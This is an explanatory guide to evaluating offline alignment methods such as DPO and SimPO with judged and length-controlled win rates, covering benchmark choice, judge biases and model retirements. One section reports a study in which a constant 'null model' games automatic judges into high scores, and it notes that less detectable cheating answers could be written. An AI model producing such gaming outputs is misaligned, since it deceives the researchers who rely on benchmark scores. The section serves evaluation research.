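# How to evaluate offline alignment methods with length-controlled win rates, and when to trust a reported gain

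## Offline alignment methods and the judged win rate

Offline alignment methods train a language model on a fixed collection of preferred and rejected responses. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. Many variants followed, including Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) in *SimPO*. Researchers usually compare these methods by win rate. Each trained model answers the same prompts, a separate language model (the judge) compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent, and the score is the judge's average preference for the trained model, in percent. The case for a new method often rests on a score a few points above that of DPO or SimPO. Whether such a gain reflects a better method depends on the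 judge, the length of the answers, how carefully the researchers tuned each method, and chance.

### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

After pretraining, a language model continues text rather than answering questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", names George W. Bush, and then continues into state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, raising the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. SFT teaches the model the question-and-answer format but gives it no examples of worse responses for comparison.

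A preference pair is one prompt with two responses, one preferred and one rejected. Human labellers used to make the choice, but Lambert notes that a strong language model now rates the responses in most of the popular datasets. Meng and colleagues built some of their pairs with a smaller scoring model. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and sampled five responses to each from the model they were about to train. They then scored the responses with a ranking model called PairRM, keeping the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.

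An offline method trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, and the model generates nothing during training. In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers instead fit a reward model (a network that scores responses) to the preference data. The language model then repeatedly writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and developers use the scores to update the language model, so the training data change as the model changes. Meng and colleagues' procedure still counts as offline, even though the starting model wrote the responses, because the sampling happened once, before training. As training goes on, the model becomes less like the starting model that wrote those responses.

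Offline methods are cheaper and simpler, but their best results seem slightly worse. Lambert reads several controlled comparisons as putting DPO slightly behind methods that train on fresh samples. Developers still use offline training, and in *Lecture 6* Lambert lists Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all from the last two months of 2025, as models trained with DPO or a related method. He also holds that the choice among DPO-like algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data. If he is right, the true differences between offline methods are mostly small and therefore hard to measure.

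### What DPO rewards

DPO starts from the same goal as the reinforcement-learning recipe, which is to maximise reward while staying close to a reference model, normally the supervised fine-tuned model from which training begins. A constant β sets how heavily the objective penalises distance from the reference. For any given prompt, this problem has a known exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\cdot\frac{e^{\,r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

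Here y is a response to the prompt, r(y) its reward, and π_ref(y) the probability that the reference model assigns to it. The best possible model π* scales each of the reference model's probabilities up or down according to reward. Z makes the probabilities add to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice.

Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round. Solved for the reward, it reads

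$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

They then put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choice in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both carry the same Z, and it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can read off the two language models:

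$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(y_w)-r_\theta(y_l)\big)\right],\qquad r_\theta(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The preferred response is y_w and the rejected one is y_l (for "winner" and "loser"). E is the average over all preference pairs in the dataset. The model being trained is π_θ, and training adjusts its parameters θ to lower the loss, while the reference model π_ref stays frozen. The reward that π_θ implies for a response y is r_θ(y). The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

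DPO rewards a response according to how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the reference model, and training raises that reward for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. At the start the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss for every pair is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of a preferred response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected response by 5. With β at 0.1, the term in brackets is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss falls to 0.31.

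The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it would be the same if the preferred response had fallen by 5 and the rejected one by 15. Lambert points out that DPO training often makes both responses less probable, with the rejected one falling faster, and that nobody knows well how this affects the model's other behaviour.

DPO gives a pair's update more weight the more strongly the model's implied rewards favor the rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting and found that the language model could degenerate.

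### What SimPO rewards

Meng and colleagues criticized the DPO reward because it requires a reference model during training, which uses extra memory and computation. They also argued that the reward doesn't match how the trained model generates text, since generation uses no reference model and roughly follows the average log-probability of the tokens. A preferred response can have a high DPO reward because its probability rose a lot relative to the reference model, yet still have a lower average log-probability than the rejected response. In their experiments with DPO, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

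SimPO makes the average log-probability itself the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)-\gamma\big)\right],\qquad s_\theta(y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

SimPO's reward, s_θ(y), takes the place of r_θ(y). |y| is the number of tokens in a response, and dividing by it turns a total into an average. Without the division, long responses would start at a disadvantage, since every extra token lowers the total, and training would have to inflate their probability to compensate. Meng and colleagues found that removing it biased the model towards longer and worse answers. The remaining symbol, γ, is the target reward margin, a positive number by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. (The difference between two methods' win rates is a different quantity and goes by the name of gain.)

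If the tokens of a preferred response have an average log-probability of −0.8 and those of a rejected one average −1.2, then with β at 2 the rewards are −1.6 and −2.4, and the preferred response leads by 0.8. With γ at 1, that lead is smaller than the margin, so the bracket holds −0.2, σ gives 0.45, and the loss is 0.80. With γ at 0, the same pair has a loss of 0.37. The margin therefore makes training keep widening the gap in pairs that are already in the right order. Meng and colleagues found that answer quality rose with γ at first and then fell.

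β plays a different role in the DPO and SimPO losses. In DPO, it comes from the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In SimPO, it only scales the reward, with good values between 2.0 and 2.5. Nothing in the SimPO loss keeps the model close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to prevent drift, and they report that the model stayed close in practice.

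The two losses are on different scales, so determining which model writes better answers requires comparing the answers themselves rather than the loss values.

### From one prompt to a raw win rate

Meng and colleagues, like many others, use AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark of 805 prompts. Suppose one prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" The trained model writes an answer, and the opponent model's answer is already on file. The evaluation code puts the two answers in random order, because a judge may favour whichever comes first, and sends them to the judge with the prompt and an instruction to pick the better one.

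In AlpacaEval's first version the code read the verdict as a plain win or loss. The current version looks instead at the log-probabilities behind the judge's verdict and converts them into a preference between 0 and 1. If the judge puts 80% on the first answer, and the first answer was the opponent's, the trained model gets 0.20 for that prompt. Two identical answers get half each. The raw win rate is the average of these preferences over all prompts, times 100. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write it as

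$$\text{winrate}(m,b)=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m,z_b,x)\right]$$

where m is the evaluated model, b the opponent model, z_m and z_b their answers to prompt x, and f the judge's preference for z_m.

Here is an invented benchmark of five prompts:

| Prompt | Answer shown first | Judge's probability for the first answer | Preference for the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | trained model | 0.90 | 0.90 |
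| 2 | opponent | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | opponent | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 4 | trained model | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | opponent | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The last column adds up to 2.20, and dividing by the five prompts gives a raw win rate of 44%. If the code had counted only wins and losses, the trained model would have won prompts 1 and 3 and scored 40%. The continuous score also reflects that the model lost prompt 5 by a smaller margin than prompt 4.

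If prompt 4 were replaced with one on which the trained model scores 0.95, the raw win rate would jump to 62%, even though the model had not changed. The standard error measures this sensitivity to the choice of prompts. It is the typical distance between an estimate, such as a win rate, and the value it would take with unlimited data. It shrinks as the number of prompts grows, and AlpacaEval prints it beside each win rate.

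That standard error covers the choice of prompts but not the variation between training runs. A number called the training seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order in which the model sees the pairs. Changing only the seed produces a somewhat different model with a somewhat different win rate. Lambert calls this the trickier source of noise. Anyone can run more tests on a finished model, but if the researchers trained it only once, those tests can't distinguish a better method from a lucky run.

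### What 50% means

A model compared with its own answers scores 50%, and AlpacaEval's leaderboard lists the opponent model at 50.0 for this reason. The scale is symmetric, so if a trained model scores 44%, its opponent scores 56%. A score of 50% therefore means that this judge rates the two models equal overall on these prompts. Their answers may still differ, since one model could win every coding question and lose every request for advice.

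Scores far below 50% are normal and can still show improvement. When Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on public data, its raw win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger commercial model, rose from 6.2% after supervised fine-tuning to 20.8% after SimPO. Scores above 50% need more suspicion. Their best model, with 9 billion parameters, reached 65.9% against the same opponent. Lambert says that small models that beat GPT-4 on chat benchmarks in the early years of DPO did not match it in general use.

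### Why the methods meet a third model

DPO and SimPO are usually each judged against the same opponent rather than against each other, and the reader subtracts one win rate from the other. The main reason is that this takes fewer judged runs. Meng and colleagues compared nine offline methods and the supervised fine-tuned starting model. Ten models need ten runs against a common opponent, while a full set of head-to-head comparisons would take 45, and they had four training set-ups to evaluate. A common opponent also lets later researchers compare their own score with a published one without obtaining the earlier model, provided that they use the same prompts, judge and opponent answers.

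The drawback of subtracting scores is that the same gain in points can mean different things. In the Mistral-7B experiment, DPO scored 12.5% and SimPO 20.8%, a gain of 8.3 points. If the Bradley-Terry model described the judge's choices exactly, those scores would imply that SimPO beats DPO head to head about 65% of the time. The same gain centred on 50% would imply only about 58%. The judge's choices may not follow Bradley-Terry, in which case the two scores don't determine the head-to-head result. A researcher who has both sets of answers and cares only about these two methods can have the judge compare the answers directly.

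### Two meanings of "baseline"

Papers use the word "baseline" for two different things. In Meng and colleagues' summary of their benchmarks, the "Baseline Model" column lists GPT-4 Turbo for AlpacaEval. A few lines later, a paragraph headed "Baselines" introduces the rival training methods. GPT-4 Turbo is the opponent model, the fixed model whose answers every evaluated model has to beat. DPO, one of the rival methods, is a comparison method, an existing training method that the new one is meant to improve on.

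"Baseline" can mean either the comparison method or the opponent model. On Mistral-7B, SimPO's win rate was 8.3 points higher than that of DPO, the comparison method, but SimPO still lost to the opponent model about four times in five. "SimPO outperforms the baseline" is therefore true only if "baseline" means DPO.

"Reference model" also has two meanings. In the DPO loss, it is the frozen model π_ref used during training. In AlpacaEval's documentation, it is the model that the evaluated model is compared against, which is not used in training. SimPO doesn't use a reference model in the first sense, but evaluating it on AlpacaEval requires one in the second sense.

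### Chatbot Arena and the human verdict

A judge model stands in for people, so its judgments have to be checked against theirs, usually with votes from the public website Chatbot Arena. LMSYS, a collaboration between universities, opened the site in spring 2023, and Berkeley researchers later ran it as LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. It then fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes, one per model, and ranks the models by score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a total of over 3 million votes.

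Human judges also change over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tracked 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, when most of the voting took place. This is somewhat reassuring for win rates, because they measure which of two answers is better rather than whether either is good enough.

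Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" because it is the largest public human evaluation but probably has biases of its own. It is also far too expensive to consult each time a researcher tries a new training setting, so researchers use a judge model instead. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), an early simulator for training methods, tested how well this substitution ranks them by scoring the same methods with simulated and human annotators. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, but some pairs changed places. Human annotators put one supervised fine-tuned model ahead of another by 44.3% to 40.7%, while the simulated annotators reversed the order, 36.7% to 39.2%. Simulated annotators can therefore agree almost perfectly with humans across a whole list of methods and still disagree with them about a gap of three or four points, which is about the size of many reported gains over DPO.

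## Choosing a benchmark and a judge

A benchmark fixes the prompts, opponent model, judge and scoring rule, and changing any of them can change which method ranks first. Meng and colleagues tested every method on three benchmarks: AlpacaEval 2 (the current version), Arena-Hard v0.1 and MT-Bench. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, which is built from difficult questions that visitors typed into Chatbot Arena. Arena-Hard now has a second version. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) offers an alternative drawn from real conversations with chatbots.

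| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent model | Judge | Score | Length or style correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo (`gpt-4-1106-preview`) | the same model | raw and length-controlled win rate | regression on answer length |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 (`gpt-4-0314`) | GPT-4 Turbo (`gpt-4-1106-preview`) | win rate | none by default; optional control for length and formatting |
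| MT-Bench | 80, each with a follow-up | none | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | average grade from 1 to 10 | none |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 500 | probably o3-mini | must be stated with each score | win rate | must be stated with each score |
| WildBench | 1,024 | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B-chat | GPT-4 Turbo | WB-Reward, from −100 to 100, or WB-Score, a rescaled grade | a slight win becomes a tie if the winning answer is much longer |

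The length-controlled win rate (LC) is an estimate of what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length.

The entries for Arena-Hard v2, which come from two benchmark-tracking sites, are less certain than the others. LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2* describes a set of 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena and WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, OpenAI's o3-mini scores exactly 50, as a model would against itself, so it is probably the opponent. LLM Stats also lists a 98.6% correlation with human rankings for the new version, but Li and colleagues published that figure in 2024 for v0.1, so it isn't evidence about the new prompts.

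### How the prompts affect the result

AlpacaEval's prompts are mostly simple requests for information, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" Lin and colleagues found that 6% of the prompts involve coding, 3% involve mathematics, and more than 20 are requests for recipes.

Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard from harder prompts. They sorted 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts into 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo count how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity, complexity and a need for specialist knowledge. They discarded prompts with fewer than six, dropped topics with a low average, and drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. Programming makes up over 57% of Arena-Hard by Lin and colleagues' count. For WildBench, Lin and colleagues removed tasks that several language models had all rated easy, but kept the mix of tasks close to that of the original conversations.

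These differences matter for SimPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained with SimPO, reached an LC of 44.7%, while Meta's own Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters reached only 34.4%. The larger model led on WildBench, with a WB-Score of 60.4 against 53.9, and on Arena-Hard, by 41.1% to 33.8%. Lin and colleagues found that the small model kept up only on information-seeking and creative tasks. They attribute its surprising lead on AlpacaEval to that benchmark's choice of tasks and its weaker instructions to the judge.

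SimPO raised the small model's WB-Score on WildBench from 45.7 to 53.9, with gains in every category. AlpacaEval 2 therefore got the direction of the change right but overestimated the small model's strength. However, Lin and colleagues compared SimPO with the starting model, so their result doesn't show whether SimPO beats DPO on these tasks.

### Separability

To rank two methods, a benchmark needs scores precise enough to tell them apart, which Li and colleagues call separability. They resampled each benchmark's judgments 100 times to put a 95% confidence interval around every model's score, then calculated the share of model pairs whose intervals did not overlap. Of the 190 pairs among their 20 models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4%, AlpacaEval 2 separated 83.2% when scored by length-controlled win rate, and MT-Bench separated only 22.6%.

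A rank correlation does not show this weakness. MT-Bench's ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.90 with Chatbot Arena's, close to Arena-Hard's 0.93, even though the order of most pairs of models on MT-Bench could have been due to chance.

Separability measures only precision. A judge that strongly favors bulleted lists could separate models confidently but rank them in the wrong order. Li and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which compares the benchmark with Chatbot Arena. A pair of models scores +1 if both separate it and rank the same model higher, −1 if they rank the pair in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate it. The average was 0.91 for Arena-Hard, 0.83 for AlpacaEval 2 and 0.27 for MT-Bench.

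Meng and colleagues also report that MT-Bench separates training methods poorly and that small differences on it may be random, probably because it has few questions and the judge grades each answer separately. SimPO's gains over DPO in their four set-ups support this. The "Base" set-ups start from a model that they fine-tuned on public data, and the "Instruct" set-ups start from a model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions.

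| Set-up | AlpacaEval 2 LC, DPO → SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO → SimPO | MT-Bench (GPT-4 Turbo as judge), DPO → SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 → 21.5 (+6.4) | 10.4 → 16.6 (+6.2) | 5.9 → 6.0 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 → 32.1 (+5.3) | 16.3 → 21.0 (+4.7) | 6.3 → 6.6 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 → 22.0 (+3.8) | 15.9 → 23.4 (+7.5) | 6.5 → 6.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 → 44.7 (+4.4) | 32.6 → 33.8 (+1.2) | 7.0 → 7.0 |

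With GPT-4 as the judge instead, DPO and SimPO tied again in the Llama-3-Instruct set-up, at 8.0. The starting model scored 8.1, although its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14 points below DPO's.

The two win-rate benchmarks separate the methods better, but the size of the gain differs between them. For Llama-3-Base, the gain is twice as large on Arena-Hard as on AlpacaEval 2. For Llama-3-Instruct, it is less than a third as large on Arena-Hard. The ranking of some methods also changes. In the Llama-3-Base set-up, IPO, another offline method, scored 17.8% on Arena-Hard to DPO's 15.9%, but 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2 to DPO's 18.2%.

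A separability above 80% is also weak evidence that a benchmark can distinguish two methods trained on the same data from the same starting model. Li and colleagues' 20 models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama-2-70B, so many of the pairs were easy to separate. Better prompts do improve separability. When Li and colleagues applied their selection procedure to WildChat, 250 selected prompts separated 86.7% of model pairs, compared with 75.6% for 250 random ones.

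AlpacaEval 2 is worth running for a comparison with DPO or SimPO because both methods have published scores on it. Arena-Hard or WildBench is worth adding because its prompts are very different from AlpacaEval 2's. MT-Bench adds little when the methods perform similarly.

### The retirement of the default judge

AlpacaEval 2 uses the same model, `gpt-4-1106-preview`, as its default judge and opponent, and researchers can reach it only through OpenAI's servers. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would shut the model down on 26 March 2026. In April 2026 it issued another notice, which gave the date as 23 October 2026.

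In early June, OpenAI's list of retirements, *Deprecations*, showed both the March and October dates under upcoming shutdowns. By early August, OpenAI had moved the March date to past shutdowns and stated that access had ended then, but it still listed the same model for shutdown in October. The October notice appeared four weeks after the March date, which suggests that the model was still running for at least some customers. The two entries contradict each other, and the quickest way to check whether a given account has access is to send the model a test request. Evaluations planned for after 23 October should not depend on it.

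Other benchmarks have the same problem. `gpt-4-0314`, the opponent in Arena-Hard v0.1, is on the March list. The October list includes o3-mini and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, one of WildBench's three opponents.

Losing access to the baseline model does little harm if its answers are saved, as they are for AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The evaluation code reads those answers instead of querying the model. The judge's saved verdicts on earlier models also remain useful, since anyone can use them to recompute an average, a confidence interval or a length correction.

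Once the judge is gone, however, nobody can use it to score new answers, so a method invented next year can't be scored by the judge that researchers used for DPO and SimPO in 2024. Researchers also can't check whether the old judge would give the same verdicts again, or how rewording its instructions would change them. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but few academic groups are likely to pay for that.

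If a new method is scored by one judge and compared with published DPO and SimPO scores from another, the difference combines the effect of the method with the effect of the judge. In Meng and colleagues' Llama-3-Instruct results, DPO and SimPO both average 8.0 on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as judge and 7.0 with GPT-4 Turbo. A new method that GPT-4 Turbo graded at 7.5 would be half a point better than SimPO under the same judge, but would look half a point worse if compared with SimPO's GPT-4 score.

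The remedy is to score every method again with the new judge. Meng and colleagues released their trained DPO and SimPO models, so a later researcher can generate answers from them and score those alongside the new method's answers. Li and colleagues put the cost of an AlpacaEval 2 run at $10 per model in 2024.

The replacement judge must also support the scoring rule. AlpacaEval's continuous preferences require log-probabilities, so if a provider returns only text, the researcher has to count wins and losses instead.

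OpenAI's suggested replacements are a poor guide to choosing a judge that will stay available. For `gpt-4-1106-preview`, it first recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1, then GPT-5.5, and by August GPT-5.6 Sol. It has already scheduled the original GPT-5 snapshot for shutdown on 11 December 2026.

### The judge's instructions

The same model can judge well or badly depending on how researchers set up the task. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) gave judge models pairs of answers written by a single language model, one correct and one incorrect, so guessing would be right half the time. Claude 3.5 picked the correct answer 68% of the time with the Arena-Hard set-up and 59% with AlpacaEval's, while GPT-4o mini did so 63% and 56% of the time. On mathematics, Claude 3.5's figures were 86% and 63%.

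One likely reason is that the Arena-Hard instructions have the judge write its own solution before comparing the answers. This didn't help much with code, where Claude 3.5 chose correctly only 54% of the time with the Arena-Hard set-up and 52% with AlpacaEval's. So when two models of similar strength answer a programming question, the verdict may depend on something other than whether the program works.

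A score depends on both the judge model and its instructions, so a paper that reports only "we used GPT-4 as the judge" leaves out the prompt, which readers need to interpret the score.

### Position and formatting

Length is the best-known bias of judge models, but there are others. Li, Lin, Dubois and their colleagues measured these biases in 2024 on GPT-4 Turbo and its contemporaries. Current judges may behave differently, so the measurements are worth repeating on whichever judge is in use.

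AlpacaEval randomizes the order of the two answers, so position bias, such as a preference for the first answer, doesn't systematically help one model, but it still adds some noise. Suppose a judge adds 0.10 to its preference for the answer it reads first and subtracts 0.10 from the other. Over 805 prompts, the random order will rarely put the trained model first exactly half the time. This imbalance typically shifts the win rate by 0.10/√805, or about 0.35 percentage points. If the judge scored two models separately, each with its own random order, the typical shift in the gain between them is about 0.5 points. That matters little for a gain of six points, but more for a gain of one.

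Li and colleagues remove this noise by having the judge compare every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, so 500 prompts yield 1,000 verdicts. But if the judge picks the first answer whenever two answers are close in quality, the two verdicts average to a tie, which cancels the bias but doesn't show which answer was better.

To measure the effect of formatting, Li and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on Arena-Hard with different style instructions. The model scored 44.9% when told to use markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists, and 37.5% when told not to. Formatting can make an answer clearer, so the 7.4-point difference may not all be bias, but it is as large as SimPO's biggest gain over DPO on that benchmark.

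Li and colleagues then added terms for answer length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry model that produces the scores. With this correction, the plain version led by 39.9% to 34.9%. The correction reversed the advantage of markdown rather than removing it, so the corrected score isn't neutral either. Preference training can easily change how often a model uses lists and bold text. If a gain appears only with the correction, or only without it, it may come from formatting.

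### Rankings that depend on the opponent

A judge may favour model A over model B, B over C, and C over A, in which case no single ranking can describe its preferences. Comparing every model with one fixed opponent hides this problem, because the resulting scores can always be ranked.

WildBench gives some idea of how much depends on the opponent, since Lin and colleagues used three. For WB-Reward, the judge decides whether each answer is much better, slightly better, equal, slightly worse or much worse than the opponent's, and these verdicts count as 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. The averages, multiplied by 100, were as follows for four of the models:

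| Evaluated model | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Against Claude 3 Haiku | Against Llama-2-70B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −16.6 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | −19.0 | 31.9 | 50.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −20.4 | 34.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3-8B trained with SimPO | −22.5 | 18.9 | 45.7 |

Against GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash ranks first and Claude 3 Opus third. Against Claude 3 Haiku, the order of the top three is reversed. The SimPO model trails Gemini by 7.4 points against Haiku but leads it by 3.2 against Llama-2. If the Bradley-Terry model held, the order would be the same against every opponent, except for chance variation. Chance could explain some of the smaller gaps, and only direct comparisons between the models could prove a cycle. Still, a lead of two or three points against one opponent may not hold against another.

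Lin and colleagues average the three scores for this reason. They also found that Haiku, the middle of the three in strength, gave the closest match to human votes. Judging two methods directly against each other avoids the problem altogether.

### Favour towards related models, and whether the order holds

Judge models also tend to favour their own answers and those of related models. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher on average than human voters did, and ranked Anthropic's Claude models lower.

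The same bias could enter a comparison of offline methods through the training data, because a language model often supplies the preference labels. If the judge comes from the same model family, a training method can raise its win rate by fitting that family's preferences more closely. That gain might not appear with another judge or with human readers.

Dubois and colleagues examined favouritism by running AlpacaEval with judges from three companies. GPT-4 Turbo was the opponent throughout, so its own score is 50.0 under every judge. The other four models had these win rates against it:

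| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

The scores depend heavily on the judge. Mistral Large gets 32.7% from GPT-4 Turbo and 45.5% from itself, a rise of 12.8 points. Some of that rise reflects higher scoring overall, since Mistral Large also scored the three other models below the opponent an average of 6.9 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did. Claude 3 Opus scored the three models besides itself in that group an average of 5.6 points lower than GPT-4 Turbo did, but scored itself 2.9 points higher. Relative to how they scored the other models, Mistral Large favoured itself by about 6 points and Claude 3 Opus by about 8.5. Neither ranked itself above GPT-4 Turbo.

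The order of the five models is the same under every judge, and Dubois and colleagues call the ranking surprisingly stable. This is reassuring for models that differ this much, but it is a weak test for methods a few points apart, because only one neighbouring pair lies within five points under GPT-4 Turbo. In that pair, Mistral Large leads the older GPT-4 by 2.5 points under GPT-4 Turbo, by 7.7 under Claude 3 Opus, and by 11.2 when Mistral Large is itself the judge. Across the four neighbouring pairs, replacing GPT-4 Turbo with another judge changed the gap by 6.2 points on average. SimPO's LC gains over DPO were between 3.8 and 6.4 points, so a 6.2-point change in the wrong direction could erase most of them.

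The risk for DPO and SimPO is probably smaller than this average suggests. Models trained with the two methods from the same starting model and on the same preference pairs should produce more similar answers than models from different companies do, so a judge's biases would affect both about equally. But results from five models from three companies can't show how much smaller the risk is.

With more models, the order does change from judge to judge. Li and colleagues ranked their 20 models with four judges and compared each ranking with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation was 0.95 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo, but only 0.77 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 for Llama-3-70B. Because these correlations differ, the judges' rankings must also differ from each other.

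Lin and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large gave very similar results on WildBench, and they recommend using a single judge to save money. Their judges worked from a checklist of five to ten questions written for each task, such as whether an essay exceeds the 1,200 words requested, which may leave less room for individual preference. Their advice is sensible for ranking 40 assorted models, but a second judge is worth the small extra expense when the whole claim rests on a difference of a few points between two methods.

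### High scores for constant answers

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that returned the same irrelevant text to every prompt. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, and scored 83.0% on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Meng and colleagues' best model, which answered the questions, had reached 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 59.1% on Arena-Hard.

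The result shows that a high score alone doesn't establish that the answers are useful. It doesn't imply that DPO or SimPO training would produce similar text by accident, because the researchers designed the text to exploit the judging process. Correcting for length did not prevent this, because the text did not exploit length.

Counting how often a model gives nearly the same answer to unrelated prompts would expose a null model in minutes. But the researchers warn that someone could use a language model to write less noticeable cheating answers. Those could pass a duplicate count, so someone would have to read the answers to catch them.

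### A procedure for judging

1. Fix the judge's version and instructions before seeing any results. Otherwise it is too easy to settle on the judge that happens to favour the new method. Use a dated version and record its exact name, its settings and the full text of the instructions. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, for instance, specify the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 mini at temperature 0, which keeps random variation in its output to a minimum. Avoid preview models, since OpenAI may retire them at two weeks' notice, against at least six months for generally available ones. An open-weight judge, whose files a researcher can download and keep, avoids the problem of retirement altogether, provided that it judges well enough. Save every answer and every verdict.

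2. Have the judge compare each pair in both orders, and average the two preferences. If the trained model gets 0.70 when its answer comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, it scores 0.55 on that prompt. AlpacaEval then takes 1,610 judgments per model instead of 805. Report how often the verdict flipped, because frequent flips mean that the judge could barely tell the answers apart.

3. Add a second judge from another family, and have it score every method, including DPO and SimPO. Ideally it should be unrelated to the opponent and to the model that labelled the preference pairs. Li and colleagues found that combining GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human rankings slightly better than either judge did alone. An average can hide a disagreement, though, so report the two gains separately as well. If the judges disagree about which method is better, the comparison has not produced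 a winner.

4. Check a random sample against people who don't know which method wrote which answer. Hossain and colleagues had two experienced annotators score the same 300 outputs as their judge, at about eight minutes each, which comes to 40 hours per person. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance. The judge's rank correlation with them was 0.60 and 0.56. Hossain and colleagues treat these figures as close, but the two statistics have different scales, so it is better to compute the same one for both comparisons. A sample of 300 tests the judge rather than the gain. Even with perfect annotators, a win rate near 50% on that many prompts is uncertain by about six points in either direction, so the useful result is the kind of answer on which the judge and the people disagree. If the judge sides with the new method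 mainly on answers that people find padded, over-formatted or wrong, the gain is not evidence of a better method.

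## Controlling for response length

Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a model's win rate can rise because it writes more. Dubois and colleagues measured this effect by giving several models an extra instruction, either to answer in as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information. Judged against its own ordinary answers, GPT-4 Turbo had a raw win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Its length-controlled win rate (LC) changed much less, from 41.9% to 51.6%.

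| Model | Raw win rate: concise, standard, verbose | Range | LC: concise, standard, verbose | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9, 50.0, 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9, 50.0, 51.6 | 9.7 |
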